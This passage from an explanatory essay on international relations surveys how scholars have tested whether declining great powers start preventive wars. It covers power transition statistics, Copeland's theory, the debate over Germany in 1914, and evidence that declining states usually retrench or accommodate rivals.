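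Levy traced this disagreement in *Roundtable XII-2* (DiCicco, Chong and colleagues, 2020), a set of reviews of a book by the political scientist Steve Chan. He pointed out that a challenger that attacks before it is stronger than the leader will probably lose, and would do better to wait. The leader can see this too, which gives it a reason to attack first. Some power transition theorists reply that a leader that started a preventive war would break its own rules and might split its alliances. Levy was not persuaded, because allies who benefit from the existing order should worry more about a new leader imposing a different one. He treats an attack by the rising state and a preventive war by the declining one as two separate ways a transition can lead to war.

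Power transition theorists say some transitions stay peaceful because the rising state is not dissatisfied. The American economy passed Britain's between 1875 and 1880, and in their view there was no war because the United States accepted the British-led order and only wanted a larger share of its benefits. Chan's account suggests another reason for the peace. Relations between Britain and the United States were very tense during the American Civil War, but by the time of their dispute over Venezuela's border in 1895, Germany had become a greater threat to Britain.

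Choosing between these explanations is hard without a measure of dissatisfaction. Researchers have tried comparing states' alliances and the interest rates they pay on loans, but Levy's review found no consensus on any indicator, and most tests leave dissatisfaction out. Without an agreed measure, the theory is hard to refute, because a researcher can always infer from a peaceful transition that the rising state was satisfied. Dissatisfied states also don't always try to change the international order by force.

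### War at parity and war during an overtaking

Organski and Kugler tested the theory on pairs of the strongest powers between 1860 and 1975, using gross national product to measure power. They divided the years into periods of about two decades and recorded whether each pair went to war in each period:

| Power within the pair | War | No war |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 0 | 4 |
| Roughly equal, no overtaking | 0 | 6 |
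| Roughly equal, one state overtaking the other | 5 | 5 |

The often repeated finding that half of all overtakings led to war comes from these data. Parity alone does not seem to lead to war in these data, since none of the six equal pairs without an overtaking fought. If the five cases of war had fallen at random among the 20 observations, the chance that all five would be overtakings is only 1.6 percent.

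That calculation wrongly treats the five pairs as independent. The study covered four wars, so at least two of the pairs fought in the same one. Levy agreed with Chan that the Franco-Prussian War and the Russo-Japanese War did not belong in the test, because none of the states that fought them was challenging Britain or the global order. That leaves the two world wars, which are too few to establish a rate.

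In 1988 Henk Houweling and Jan Siccama repeated the test on all the great powers, not just the top contenders, and used a different index of power. They again found that overtaking predicted war. Other researchers later studied regional rivalries and smaller states. J. Patrick Rhamey, who defended the theory in the same roundtable, says that studies consistently find a higher probability of war at parity. He regards when the war starts and who attacks as open questions that do not affect this core claim.

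The difference between equal power and shifting power matters a great deal for preventive war. Two states can stay equal for 50 years without either declining, and they may still fight more often than unequal states. A much weaker state usually gives way, while two equal states can each believe they would win. A high rate of war between equals therefore does not show that a power shift caused any of the wars.

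In 1992, Kim and Morrow modelled power shifts, tested the model statistically, and found no reason to think war is especially likely at the moment of overtaking. If both sides can see a shift coming, the declining state should grant more of its rival's demands as the rival grows, whether the rival is reaching 70, 100 or 130 percent of its strength. Grievances should therefore not build up and cause a war at parity. In their model, a rising state is more willing to fight if it accepts risk readily, dislikes the status quo and expects a war to do it little harm.

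The last condition is a problem for a theory of major war, because a state that expected a long and bloody war would not start one. Kim and Morrow answer that power shifts cause small wars, some of which become large when other powers join. The First World War, for example, began with Austria's attack on Serbia. They also found that tests must count allies' support, because a declining state that gains an ally may stay ahead for years after its rival has passed it in domestic resources.

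In *Lost in transition*, Lebow and Valentino (2009) reject more of the theory. They found that power transitions are very rare, mostly peaceful, and seldom the result of one economy growing faster than another. More often a war causes the transition, as when one power defeats another and overtakes it. A researcher who compares power only before and after a war could easily mistake this for a transition that caused the war.

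### Does the declining state attack?

Parity and overtaking don't show which state attacks, so testing the preventive motive requires a different comparison. Lemke (2003), in *Investigating the Preventive Motive for War*, wrote that no one had yet made a general statistical study of the motive. He defined it in measurable terms and found that it was often present when states fought but had no consistent effect on the probability of war. Rhamey cites the same article as evidence that leading states are less likely to attack a challenger than to be attacked by one that has overtaken them.

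Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, used a statistical model to forecast each state's future power instead of measuring past changes, and reached a different result. The theory is about what leaders expect, and past changes in power may be a poor guide to that. A state that has grown for ten years may have finished growing, while one that has only begun to build railways and factories may look far more threatening than its present strength suggests. Bell and Johnson found that the higher a state's expected chance of winning a future war, the more likely the other state in the pair was to start a war against it.

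This is better evidence for preventive war than any result about parity, because it is forward-looking and concerns who attacked whom. It is still indirect, since past leaders did not have the model and may have expected something quite different. The finding is also about relative risk, so it could be true even if the great majority of threatened states did nothing.

Lemke's null result is weaker evidence against the theory than it appears, since a rough measure of decline will hide a real effect. But it counts against the simple claim that measurable decline makes states dangerous. Duan's *Power transition in process* gives one reason a dominant state may not act in time, which is that it has trouble telling which state will become a challenger, partly because a rising state may be accommodating while weak.

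In an experiment, researchers don't have to guess what the players expect, because the players know exactly how far power will shift. In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) had pairs of people bargain in two stages. In each stage the rising player made an offer, and the declining player could accept it or fight. The rising player's chance of winning a fight went up between the stages. Declining players fought less often when the shift was smaller, as the bargaining model predicts. This result supports the model's logic, but it is weak evidence of how often governments would act on it, because the players had much less at stake than they would in a war.

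### How researchers measure national power

Most of these studies depend on a number for each state's power, usually the Correlates of War index. For each of its six components, the project calculates a state's share of the world total, and the index is the average of the six shares. A hypothetical pair of countries shows what this can do:

| Share of world total | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
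| Total population | 18% | 4% |
| Urban population | 20% | 6% |
| Iron and steel production | 45% | 4% |
| Energy use | 22% | 16% |
| Troops | 10% | 6% |
| Military spending | 11% | 36% |
| **Index** | **21%** | **12%** |

Country A scores 75 percent higher, although Country B spends more than three times as much on its armed forces. Two of the six components count people, and steel has as much weight as the military budget. The index has no component for nuclear weapons, the quality of equipment or technological skill.

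These choices affect how researchers classify China's rise. According to Rhamey, the index shows China passing the United States in the late 1990s, but it doesn't properly account for China's ability to project force beyond its borders. Some power transition researchers instead used gross domestic product adjusted for local prices and projected that China would be ahead by 2020. At market exchange rates, the American economy is still larger. Depending on the measure, a researcher would record either an overtaking without war a quarter of a century ago or no overtaking yet.

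Power transition researchers have tried to improve on raw totals by also measuring political capacity, meaning how well a government can draw on its country's resources. This helps with large, poorly governed states but does not settle which kind of power matters. Levy notes that Organski's followers, by relying on economic output, in effect study the global system and neglect land armies. Armies mattered more in Europe, where states fought over the continent itself. Great powers have often formed alliances against a state that threatened to dominate Europe, but rarely against the leading sea and trading power, so a study that combines the two systems will combine cases with different risks.

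### Allison's 12 wars in 16 rivalries

The best-known count, the *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, does not use indexes. It comes from the Belfer Center, the research centre of Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist who popularised the danger of a rising power as "Thucydides's Trap". It lists 16 cases since the late fifteenth century in which a major rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and twelve of them ended in war. The four exceptions are Portugal and Spain in the 1490s, Britain and the United States around 1900, the United States and the Soviet Union, and Britain and France facing a reunited Germany after 1990.

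The project's staff chose the cases from well-known histories and surveys of great-power politics. When historians disagreed, they followed *The New Cambridge Modern History*. They counted a conflict as a war if it killed at least 1,000 people in a year. The Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology* acknowledges that there is no agreed measure of national power, but argues that the project avoids the usual problems of selection bias because the staff tried to include every case, not a sample.

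That defence works only if the list is nearly complete, and a list drawn from history books will probably miss rises that did not lead to war. One of the project's sources was Levy's own survey of great-power wars. The list may also miss rises that did lead to war. The Case File mentions that France fought Hapsburg Spain in the seventeenth century and overtook it, which Levy considers a clear power transition, but does not include this among the 16 cases.

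Graduate students and faculty at New York University repeated the exercise and complained that the project never formally defined a "rising" or a "ruling" power. Their own list had 21 cases, but they left three out of the calculation because dynastic succession or religion had driven the conflict. They still found a high probability of war, though no such war in the most recent period. Dropping cases that differ from modern rivalries is reasonable, but it makes the rate depend on one more judgement about each case.

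Lebow and Valentino's finding that most transitions are peaceful predates Allison's list. The two results differ partly because Allison counts states that threatened to displace the leader, which a state can do without overtaking it for long, as Germany did twice. A 2016 article in Washington Monthly, which draws on Lebow's data, also disputes the idea that a state's rise pushes it and the leader toward war. It argues that leading powers have invariably tried to bring rising ones into international society, and that rising powers such as Prussia, Japan and the United States wanted to join the great powers, not fight them. "Invariably" is too strong, since in 1521 Francis I of France, alarmed by the growth of Hapsburg power, pushed his allies to invade Hapsburg lands.

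The French attack looks preventive, but others on the list do not. The Ottomans were a rising power when they attacked Hungary in 1526, as was Sweden when it landed in Germany in 1630. The project also classifies Japan in 1941 as the rising power, yet Japan's leaders attacked because they expected to be weaker later. It lists the First World War as a struggle between Britain and a rising Germany. Levy objects in his review that their naval race was largely over by 1912 and that Germany's main fear was a stronger Russia allied with France. Germany was thus rising relative to Britain but expected to decline relative to Russia. The figure of 12 in 16 includes all of these wars, so it is not the rate at which declining states attack.

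Allison has answered some of the criticism. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that he thinks war between the United States and China becomes more likely as China catches up, but is not inevitable. Hanania, in *The "Thucydides Trap" Does Not Explain Geopolitics*, cites an appendix in which Allison concedes that his data set is too small to establish statistical laws. Allison says his purpose was to explore a pattern. This is a fair defence of the case histories, but it weakens the 75 percent figure that made them famous. Even if the 16 cases were a random sample, 12 wars would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 48 to 93 percent.

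Hamilton and Fisher (2024) add in *Opening the Thucydides trap* that Allison's version simplifies older debates about what power is and how changes in it cause war. *Thucydides' Trap or Alliance Trap?* also points out that the rate of war across a group of rivalries is not the same as the odds of war in a single case. Most of the 16 rivalries took place before nuclear weapons existed, and many were between European monarchies that shared a border.

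### Why a higher risk can still be a low one

Allison's list also lacks a comparison group. Many of the rivalries lasted for decades, and early modern great powers fought often whether or not one of them was rising. Suppose any two of them had a 2 percent chance of going to war in a given year. The chance of at least one war over 50 years would be 64 percent, so a rate of 75 percent among rising and ruling powers would be only slightly above normal. Without knowing how often other pairs fought over equally long periods, nobody can tell how much of the 75 percent is due to the power shift.

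Organski and Kugler's rate of one war in two overtakings, over periods of about 20 years, is equivalent to a risk of about 3.4 percent a year. Two states that faced this risk continuously would have a 6 percent chance of staying at peace for 80 years. World Politics Review observes that no two great powers have fought each other since 1945, although the Correlates of War project treats China as a major power from 1950 and so counts the Korean War as a war between major powers. This record does not refute the older rate, because no single pair of powers has been at parity for the whole period, but it is a reason not to apply that rate unchanged today.

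A power shift can multiply the risk of war while peace remains by far the most likely outcome. In the example below, parity makes war five times as likely in any one year. The yearly risks and the one-in-four share of wars started by the declining state are both invented.

| | Far from parity | Near parity |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of war in one year | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Chance of war within 20 years | 2.0% | 9.5% |
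| Chance within 20 years that the declining state starts one | 0.5% | 2.4% |

A statistical study of these states would correctly find that parity has a very large effect on war. But more than 90 percent of the pairs near parity would get through 20 years without fighting, and only about one in 40 would see an attack by the declining state. A government could reasonably spend a great deal to reduce a 9.5 percent chance of a major war, but it would be wrong to forecast one, especially one started by the declining state.

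## Did declining powers start the major wars?

Preventive war could be rare and still be a serious danger if the rare cases were the worst wars. The political scientist Dale Copeland made that argument in *The Origins of Major War* (2000). He defines a major war as one in which all the great powers fight at full strength and at least one could cease to exist as an independent state. He studied nine, from the war between Athens and Sparta to the Second World War, and concluded that a declining great power had brought on every one.

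### Which states attack, and when

Copeland assumes that leaders want security and cannot know what their rivals will want later. From this, he argues that the state with the strongest military is the most likely to start a major war, once its leaders expect to lose their lead. Like Levy, he thinks a rising state is better off waiting, even if it wants status more than safety.

The lead that an attacker needs depends on how many great powers there are. If there are several, the others may join forces against the attacker, so Copeland expects a major war only if the declining state is clearly superior to any single rival. If there are only two, the attacker has just one rival to defeat, so a declining state may attack when the two are about equal, or sometimes even when it is weaker. Copeland points out that Sparta and Athens, Carthage and Rome, and France and the Hapsburgs all went to war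 when they were roughly equal. He therefore disagrees with scholars who think that an even balance keeps the peace, and with those who think that a world of two great powers is safer than a world of several.

Copeland also separates three kinds of power. Military power is the forces a state already has, and economic power is the output that pays for them. Potential power is the population, land and raw materials a state has not yet turned into output. The most dangerous combination is a state that leads in military power but is behind in the other two. A state that led in all three could answer a rival's military buildup with a larger one. But if the rival has far more people and resources, an arms race only delays the militarily stronger state's decline, and its leaders may conclude that the decline will be deep and inevitable. He thinks major war is most likely when they reach that conclusion.

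Germany in 1914 fits this description well. It had the strongest army in Europe, but Russia had more than twice as many people, far more land and an economy that was only beginning to industrialise. Copeland cites estimates by Jacek Kugler and William Domke that put Germany's military power in 1914 almost equal to that of Britain, France and Russia combined. Kugler and Domke wanted to explain how Germany came so close to winning, so their figures are not evidence of what German leaders believed before the war.

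### Germany in July 1914

On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Germany promised to support Austria-Hungary against Serbia, Russia took Serbia's side, and within six weeks Germany was at war with Russia, France and Britain, the three powers of the Entente. Historians have been arguing ever since about what German leaders wanted:

| Reading | What German leaders most wanted | How they saw a war with Russia and France |
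|---|---|---|
| Preventive war | To fight before Russia became too strong | The best outcome available |
| Calculated risk | A local Austrian victory that would split the Entente | A danger worth accepting |
| Support for Austria | To save a weakening ally | A defensive war |
| Domestic politics | A success abroad to steady the regime at home | A way out of internal trouble |
| Loss of control | A diplomatic victory | Something that military timetables forced on them |

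The best-known evidence for a preventive motive comes from Bethmann Hollweg, the chancellor, who said in 1918, "Lord yes, in a certain sense it was a preventive war." *The Illusion of Limited War* (Jarausch 2012, first published in 1969) reports his reasons. He thought Germany was under constant threat and war was becoming harder to avoid, and his generals had told him that Germany could fight without being defeated then, but not in two years' time. In the same conversation, however, he said that Germany could not have deserted Austria, and in 1919 he denied having encouraged Austria to attack Serbia. His testimony is useful but not decisive, because by then he had good reason to share the blame with the generals.

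Jarausch prefers the second reading. He relies on the diary of Kurt Riezler, Bethmann's assistant, which historians have disputed. In Jarausch's account, Bethmann feared Russia's growth and backed a local war in which Austria would defeat Serbia. He hoped Russia and France would stay out, but he was willing to fight them if they did not. The gamble failed when Russia ordered general mobilisation, the German army insisted on invading Belgium, and Britain entered the war. Bethmann had spent years trying to improve relations with Britain and had urged restraint on Vienna during the Balkan wars of 1912 and 1913. This suggests he was not set on war all along, although a government that wanted Britain to stay neutral in a war would also have sought good relations with it.

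Copeland goes further in *New Light on 1914*, a forum introduced by the political scientist Robert Jervis (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017). He argues that German leaders preferred a continental war to a local punishment of Serbia because this was a good chance, and perhaps the last, to fight Russia on favourable terms, and that France and Russia preferred the status quo or, failing that, a negotiated settlement. If he is right about these preferences, it matters little which army mobilised first.

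The historian Marc Trachtenberg agrees that Germany's war was preventive but finds similar thinking in Russia and France. He also thinks Germany's late interest in a settlement proves less than it seems to. In a crisis, the danger of war makes the other side compromise, so a government that hopes for a deal may still hold out until the last moment. Copeland answers that French and Russian leaders acted because they expected war within days, which in Levy's terms makes their motive preemptive, while Germany's was preventive. The historian Stephen Schuker largely agrees with Copeland and notes that preventive thinking in France and Russia was mostly confined to soldiers, who had little political power.

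Schuker doubts that anyone can reasonably call a war preventive when the threat was so vague, since German leaders had no intelligence that a rearmed Russia would turn hostile. Jervis replies that German fears do not look unreasonable. They disagree mainly about whether the war was justified. German leaders could have been wrong about Russia and still have gone to war because they feared it.

Supporters of the third reading, such as the West German historians Gerhard Ritter and Egmont Zechlin, held that Germany fought to defend itself and its ally. There is evidence for this too. Gottlieb von Jagow, the German foreign secretary, wrote on 6 July that the Habsburg empire was dissolving and losing prestige at home and abroad. But this reading overlaps with Copeland's. Losing Austria-Hungary would have made Germany much weaker relative to Russia and France, so fear of decline could also have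 led Germany to rescue its ally.

Fritz Fischer, whose work from 1961 on reopened the debate, blamed Germany's domestic instability and the belief that time was on Russia's side. Trachtenberg went back to the documents Fischer used and concluded that domestic pressure did not drive Germany to expand. Schuker finds most of Fischer's interpretations convincing.

Recent research counts most heavily against the idea that leaders lost control. Lieber argued in 2007 that German leaders provoked the war knowing that it would probably be long and bloody, and that fear of their enemies moving first was not why they attacked. Herwig, in *Military Doomsday Machine* (2011), likewise found that small groups in each capital chose war deliberately. Levy takes a middle position, judging that war was already likely when the archduke died and that leaders had a little room to avoid it, which shrank as the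 crisis went on. Lieber's evidence only partly supports Copeland, because Lieber thinks Germany wanted to dominate the continent, and it could have wanted that without fearing decline.

Levy and Vasquez, in *The Outbreak of the First World War* (2014), ask why a preventive motive would have led to war in 1914 but not in the crises of 1905, 1908–09, 1911 or 1912–13, when German leaders could have been more confident of winning. Copeland's theory suggests that Germany waited while its position was improving and fought only once its leaders saw that it was getting worse. This explains 1912 better than 1905, when the Russian army had just lost to Japan and was in no state to fight Germany. The best reply is probably that the decline did not yet look inevitable in 1905, but then the timing depends on what leaders expected and not on the balance of power alone.

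Vasquez (2014), in *Was the first world war a preventive war*, calls Copeland the clearest proponent of the view that the war was preventive, but sets a stricter standard. He counts a war as preventive only if the preventive motive was the primary cause and any other motives were absent or clearly less important. The evidence that fear of Russia influenced German leaders is strong. Showing that this fear outweighed their concern for Austria is much harder, and showing that they would have turned down an easy diplomatic victory is harder still.

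### From Sparta to Hitler

Copeland reads 1939 much the same way. Germany had rearmed before its neighbours and would lose that advantage as they caught up, while the Soviet Union had the population and resources to overtake it in the long run. Kugler and Domke put German military power in 1939–40 at almost twice that of Britain and France combined. Copeland does not deny that Hitler's racial ideology mattered, but stresses that German generals who did not fully share it had the same fear of Russia.

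Germany's decision to go to war in 1939 is weaker evidence of a preventive motive than its decision in 1914. Hitler wanted land in the east, which gave him a reason to attack whether or not Germany was going to decline. Fear of losing the lead in armaments helps explain why he went to war in 1939 rather than several years later.

The seven earlier wars are the Peloponnesian War, the Second Punic War between Rome and Carthage, the French and Hapsburg wars of the early sixteenth century, the Thirty Years' War, the wars of Louis XIV, the Seven Years' War and the Napoleonic Wars. Copeland identifies a declining state as the one that brought on each of them. A perfect record over nine wars seems unlikely to be chance. If there were only two great powers, one would always be declining relative to the other, and the probability of a coin toss picking the declining one in all nine wars would be 1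 in 512.

But when there are several great powers, most of them are losing ground to at least one other. Germany in 1914, for example, had overtaken Britain but feared Russia's growing power. If a historian could find a rival that was gaining on the attacker in nine cases out of ten, whatever the attacker's reasons for fighting, the chance of finding one in all nine wars would be 39 percent. Copeland's conditions are stricter, since the attacker must also be militarily dominant and its leaders must have feared a deep decline. But the evidence of what leaders feared is much thinner for the older wars than for 1914.

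### Decline through lost trade

In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), Copeland added that a state may expect to decline because it could lose access to foreign markets and raw materials. Liberal scholars usually argue that trade promotes peace because war would interrupt it, while realists argue that dependence on trade makes states vulnerable. Copeland thinks either can be right, depending on whether leaders expect the trade to continue.

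Copeland gives the example of a country whose output rises from 100 to 110 through trade. Its industries specialise, so if a rival later cuts off the trade, output falls to 85. The country therefore stands to lose 25, not just the 10 it gained. As long as its leaders expect trade to continue, they have good reason to keep the peace. If they expect a cut-off, they may fear decline while the economy is still doing well, and may consider war to secure what they need. Copeland applies this to Japan's attack on the United States in 1941, which followed an American oil embargo.

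Three political scientists criticised the book in the roundtable *Economic Interdependence and War* (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues, 2016). Patrick Shea pointed out that the country in the example could reorganise its economy and get back to 100. Copeland answered that this might take five years, by which time its rivals could have grown to 120 or 130. Shea also objected that Copeland never specifies how far ahead leaders look and assumes that they value the future as much as the present. Copeland defended this as a simplification that researchers can relax when studying a particular case. But assuming that leaders are this patient affects the conclusion, because patience makes war more likely in bargaining models like Fearon's.

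In Copeland's theory, the danger comes only from the state that depends more on trade. Richard Maass objected that if trade benefits that state more, its less dependent partner is losing relative power and could be the one with a reason to start a preventive war. Maass also found that most of the cases in Copeland's book are about great powers competing for a third region, such as Manchuria, and not about their trade with each other. He still thought the cases strongly supported the argument that leaders' economic forecasts affect their decisions about war.

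Copeland's *A World Safe for Commerce* (2024) follows American foreign policy from the Revolution to the rise of China. In his work on trade, a state's fear of decline depends partly on what its rival does. A state cannot easily hold back its own growth to reassure a neighbour, but it can keep selling the neighbour oil. This reduces the commitment problem but does not remove it, because the neighbour still has to believe that the sales will continue.

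### Declines that did not end in major war

Copeland began with major wars and looked for decline, so his nine cases cannot show how often decline leads to war. In a review also titled *The Origins of Major War*, Reed (2001) praised the book's range and judgement and credited it with an explanation and "some evidence". Copeland's 2015 book covers 40 periods of great-power crisis and war between 1790 and 1991, and he reports that 86.7 percent of the cases support his theory.

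Benjamin Fordham, writing in the roundtable with McAllister and colleagues, was not persuaded by Copeland's evidence. Copeland had tried to avoid selection bias by also studying the years before each crisis, to see whether tension rose as expectations worsened. Fordham objected that all of those years ended in a crisis or a war. The data therefore omit peaceful cases that would test the theory, such as relations between Britain and the United States after 1896. Fordham also questioned Copeland's division of the cases, which counted the Cold War as 11 and the Napoleonic Wars as one. A different division would give a different percentage.

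Copeland's theory in *The Origins of Major War* allows for restraint. Leaders choose among policies ranging from conciliation, through containment and deliberate crises, to all-out war. They weigh the risk of decline against the risk that a tougher policy will start a war by accident, and they should prefer a milder policy if it would slow the decline enough. In 1945, for example, American leaders worried about Russia's enormous potential for growth, and on Copeland's account they responded by taking a harder line rather than attacking. He also finds that the state expecting decline started each of the main crises of the early Cold War, including the Cuban missile crisis.

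This makes the theory more plausible but harder to test. If a declining state stays at peace, a defender of the theory can say that its decline was not deep enough, that its leaders hoped to reverse it, or that a milder policy was available. These explanations are convincing only if evidence from before the outcome was known supports them. Britain's restraint toward the United States around 1900 does little to undermine Copeland's theory, because Britain lacked the military superiority that the theory requires when there are several great powers. The Soviet Union in the 1980s is harder to explain. It was one of two superpowers, its military was roughly as strong as its rival's, and its economy was in steep decline, yet it gave up its empire in eastern Europe almost without a fight. Nuclear weapons may explain that, but then the theory needs another condition before it is much use for understanding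 the present.

Each added condition reduces the number of states likely to start a major war, so preventive war could be rare even if Copeland's theory is right. But the number of wars is a poor measure of the danger, because the two world wars killed more soldiers than all other wars between states since 1816 put together. If Copeland is right about the First World War, even if he is wrong about the other eight wars, Lindley's 15 clear cases leave out a preventive war that almost certainly killed more soldiers than all 15 combined.

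## What do declining great powers usually do?

Copeland's nine cases all ended in major war. *Graceful Decline?* (MacDonald and Parent, 2011) examined what declining states usually do by comparing the great powers that had lost ground since 1870. It found that most retrenched, cutting foreign commitments and military spending to match their reduced means.

### Great powers that lost their rank

MacDonald and Parent ranked the great powers by gross domestic product and counted a decline whenever one fell in the ranking for at least five years, which gave them 18 cases. Their Belfer Center brief on the study, *Resurrecting Retrenchment*, reports that the declining power retrenched in 11 to 15 of these cases, or 61 to 83 percent. Democracies and other states retrenched about equally often. War broke out close to the change in rank in one to four cases, or 6 to 22 percent.

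That is far below Organski and Kugler's rate of one war for every two overtakings. But MacDonald and Parent counted every drop in rank, not just those among the strongest powers, and only the wars that happened close to a drop. Their brief also doesn't identify which side started the wars, so the share of these states that launched a preventive war around the time they dropped in rank could be even lower.

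Declining powers were 26 percent less likely than the average great power to start a dispute with another state, and much less likely to escalate one. Over five years their armed forces shrank by 0.8 percent, while those of other great powers grew by 2.1 percent. Their military spending grew more slowly, by 2.2 percent compared with 8.4 percent for other great powers. Powers in steep decline signed an average of 3.6 new alliance agreements in five years, about twice the usual number. States that declined faster also retrenched more. Levy expected a fast decline to strengthen the motive for preventive war, and it may do so, but in these cases it more often led governments to retrench.

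Parent calls decline "one of the biggest causes of peace" in Notre Dame Research's *Joseph Parent on what happens when great powers decline*. He says declining states knew they were weakening and expected any war they started to end badly.

Six of the 15 states that retrenched later regained their old rank, and none of the three that didn't retrench recovered. This is weak evidence that retrenchment helps states recover. Even if it made no difference, there would be a 27 percent chance that all three would be among the 12 states that never recovered.

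In 2018 the two authors expanded the study into a book, with a revised list of 16 declines among nine great powers. The Federalist's *The Case For Continuing Foreign Policy Retrenchment After Trump* (2019) quotes the book's count. In two of the 16 cases the state kept to its existing policies and in one it expanded, which leaves 13 in which it retrenched. According to Ma (2020), *衰落大国战略收缩的机理*, a Chinese review of the book, it defines a decline as shallow if the state's share of all great-power output fell by less than two percentage points in the five years after it lost its place, and deep if the share fell by more than four.

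MacDonald and Parent, in *Twilight of the Titans*, argue that preventive war seldom solves a declining state's problem. A shallow decline isn't threatening enough to justify the risk, and a deep one usually has domestic social and economic causes that a victory abroad wouldn't remove. The rival's growth may also stall without a war. They add that a rising state has good reason to put off a confrontation, because a great war could wreck the growth its rise depends on. But this delay wouldn't reassure a declining state that looks far enough ahead if the rival is only waiting until it is dominant.

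### Britain gives way to the United States

Britain's dealings with the United States between 1895 and 1903 are the best-known example of accommodation. Britain and Venezuela had long disputed the border of British Guiana, and Venezuela broke off relations in 1887 because Britain would not accept arbitration on Venezuela's terms. *American Foreign Policy in Growth and Action* recounts that in July 1895 the American secretary of state, Richard Olney, protested that Britain's refusal violated the Monroe Doctrine, the American policy against European interference in the Americas. President Grover Cleveland then warned that the United States would resist any British occupation of the disputed land, and Britain agreed to arbitration. The tribunal awarded Britain most of the territory in 1899, so Britain's main concession was accepting that the United States had a say in the dispute.

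The canal was a bigger concession. Under a treaty of 1850, neither Britain nor the United States could have exclusive control of a canal across Central America. Treisman (2004), in *Rational Appeasement*, notes that the United States threatened to cancel this treaty in 1898–99. In 1901 Britain signed a new treaty that let the Americans build and run the canal alone. In 1902 President Theodore Roosevelt sent cavalry to the disputed border between Alaska and Canada, and a settlement the next year largely followed the American position.

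The navy followed the diplomats in pulling back. Admiral Sir John Fisher, who took charge of it in 1904, cut the squadrons in American waters to strengthen the fleet at home. He thought strength in a secondary theatre was useless without supremacy in the decisive one.

Britain lost little by these concessions. None of them endangered the British Isles or India, British ships could use the canal on equal terms, and the loser in the Alaskan settlement was mainly Canada. *Great Britain and the United States in the Far East, 1895–1903* describes all three disputes as complete American victories that caused little resentment in Britain. The two governments were also becoming friendlier. History Today's *Theodore Roosevelt and the Special Relationship with Britain* describes British neutrality in the Spanish-American War of 1898 as close to friendship, at a time when much of Europe was hostile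 to the United States.

Fighting would have badly strained Britain's forces. France and Russia were allies, and their combined battle fleets were almost as large as the Royal Navy, according to the historian Paul Kennedy, whom Treisman quotes. The Boer War, which began in 1899, tied down 300,000 British troops in South Africa at its height. In 1900 Britain also feared that Russia would use an uprising in China to seize territory there.

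But *Surrendering supremacy in the Western Hemisphere: Anglo-American relations, 1895-1905* (1996) argues that the United States was already so much stronger in the region that Britain had to yield. If so, these years are a poor test of the preventive motive, since a state prefers fighting now to fighting later only if it thinks it can win now. The American Civil War is a better test. Britain had a chance to help split its future rival in two, but it stayed out.

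### When it pays to give way

The usual objection to appeasement is that it invites more demands. Some British officials argued this at the time, and the prime minister, Lord Salisbury, wanted a tougher line on Venezuela. Economists have since formalised the argument with the example of a chain store that faces a series of new competitors. If the competitors don't know how tough the store is, it may start a ruinous price war against the first to deter the rest.

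Treisman pointed out that this ignores how the first fight weakens a state's ability to fight again. Suppose a state faces two rivals in turn. Each wants something worth 15, and each side loses 10 in a fight. If the state is strong and fresh, it can keep the whole 15 by fighting, which leaves it 5 better off than giving way. After one fight it is worn down and could save only 7.5 by fighting again, less than the 10 it would lose. The second rival can work this out, so it makes its demand and the state gives way. Fighting the first rival leaves the state 5 better off than giving way to both.

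If the state gives way to the first rival instead, it can still credibly threaten the second. A strong state would also have given way, so doing so doesn't reveal weakness. The second rival will back down if it thinks the state is at least 60 percent likely to be strong, and the state then keeps 15 without a fight.

In Treisman's model, this strategy is most likely to be the only sensible one when fighting does heavy damage and uses up much of a state's strength. He thinks Britain was in this position. It gave way over Venezuela, but France did not conclude that Britain was weak. When British and French expeditions met at Fashoda on the upper Nile in 1898, the Royal Navy mobilised and France backed down.

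Treisman contrasts this with Habsburg Spain. Early in the seventeenth century the Duke of Lerma, the king's chief minister, had made peace with England, a truce with the Dutch and a marriage alliance with France. From 1618 his successors put Spain's reputation first and fought almost every challenger. Campaigns in Italy reduced funding for the army in the Netherlands from 39 million florins in 1621–25 to 29 million in 1626–30. The Dutch responded by attacking more, capturing the Spanish treasure fleet in 1628 and occupying part of Brazil in 1630. By 1640 Catalonia and Portugal were in revolt.

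Treisman uses these histories to illustrate his logic, not to test it. In his model, the first rival's gains don't make it more dangerous later, so the model leaves out what makes preventive war tempting. He argues that giving way can make sense even if a rival will always want more, since the state gains time, but never if the rival means to destroy it in one blow. His case for appeasement doesn't hold when a state faces a single growing rival and has nobody else to deter, though there are other arguments for appeasement in other models.

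### Finding allies and building ships

Britain also responded to its decline by balancing. It built more and better warships to stay ahead of Germany, starting with HMS Dreadnought in 1906, and it made agreements with three other powers. In 1902 Britain and Japan formed an alliance in which each promised to join the other's war if the other was fighting two powers at once, which let Britain keep fewer ships in East Asia. In 1904 Britain and France settled their colonial disputes, chiefly over Egypt and Morocco. In 1907 Britain and Russia settled theirs over Persia, Afghanistan and Tibet. The agreements with France and Russia did not oblige Britain to fight Germany, but they made war with either of its old rivals much less likely.

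MacDonald and Parent's theory lists the conditions that make such a policy easier, and Britain after 1900 met nearly all of them. As Ma sets them out, a declining power retrenches more readily if it:

- no longer holds the top rank, which tends to hide decline from its leaders;
- has allies strong enough to take over some of its duties;
- can leave one region without weakening its position in others;
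- has little fear of invasion.

Britain retrenched further around 1908 than it had in the 1870s, when it stood higher and had fewer possible partners.

Accommodating one rival therefore did free resources to confront another. The return of the fleet to home waters is good evidence of this. Fashoda supports it only in part, because the canal and Alaska settlements came later. Britain avoided war with the United States, France and Russia, but in 1914 it went to war with Germany, the rival against which it had concentrated its strength. A researcher who counted each rivalry separately would record three successes for accommodation and miss their connection with the war.

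Britain allied with Japan to reduce its own burdens as it declined, but the alliance also made it easier for Japan to fight a preventive war, whether or not Britain intended that. If France had helped Russia against Japan, it would have faced war with Britain. This made it safer for Japan to attack Russia in 1904, before the Trans-Siberian Railway was finished.

### The Soviet Union lets go

The Soviet Union in the 1980s had no friendly great power to take over its commitments. Its conventional forces in central Europe were still stronger than the West's, and its declining economy gave it reason to use that advantage soon, if at all.

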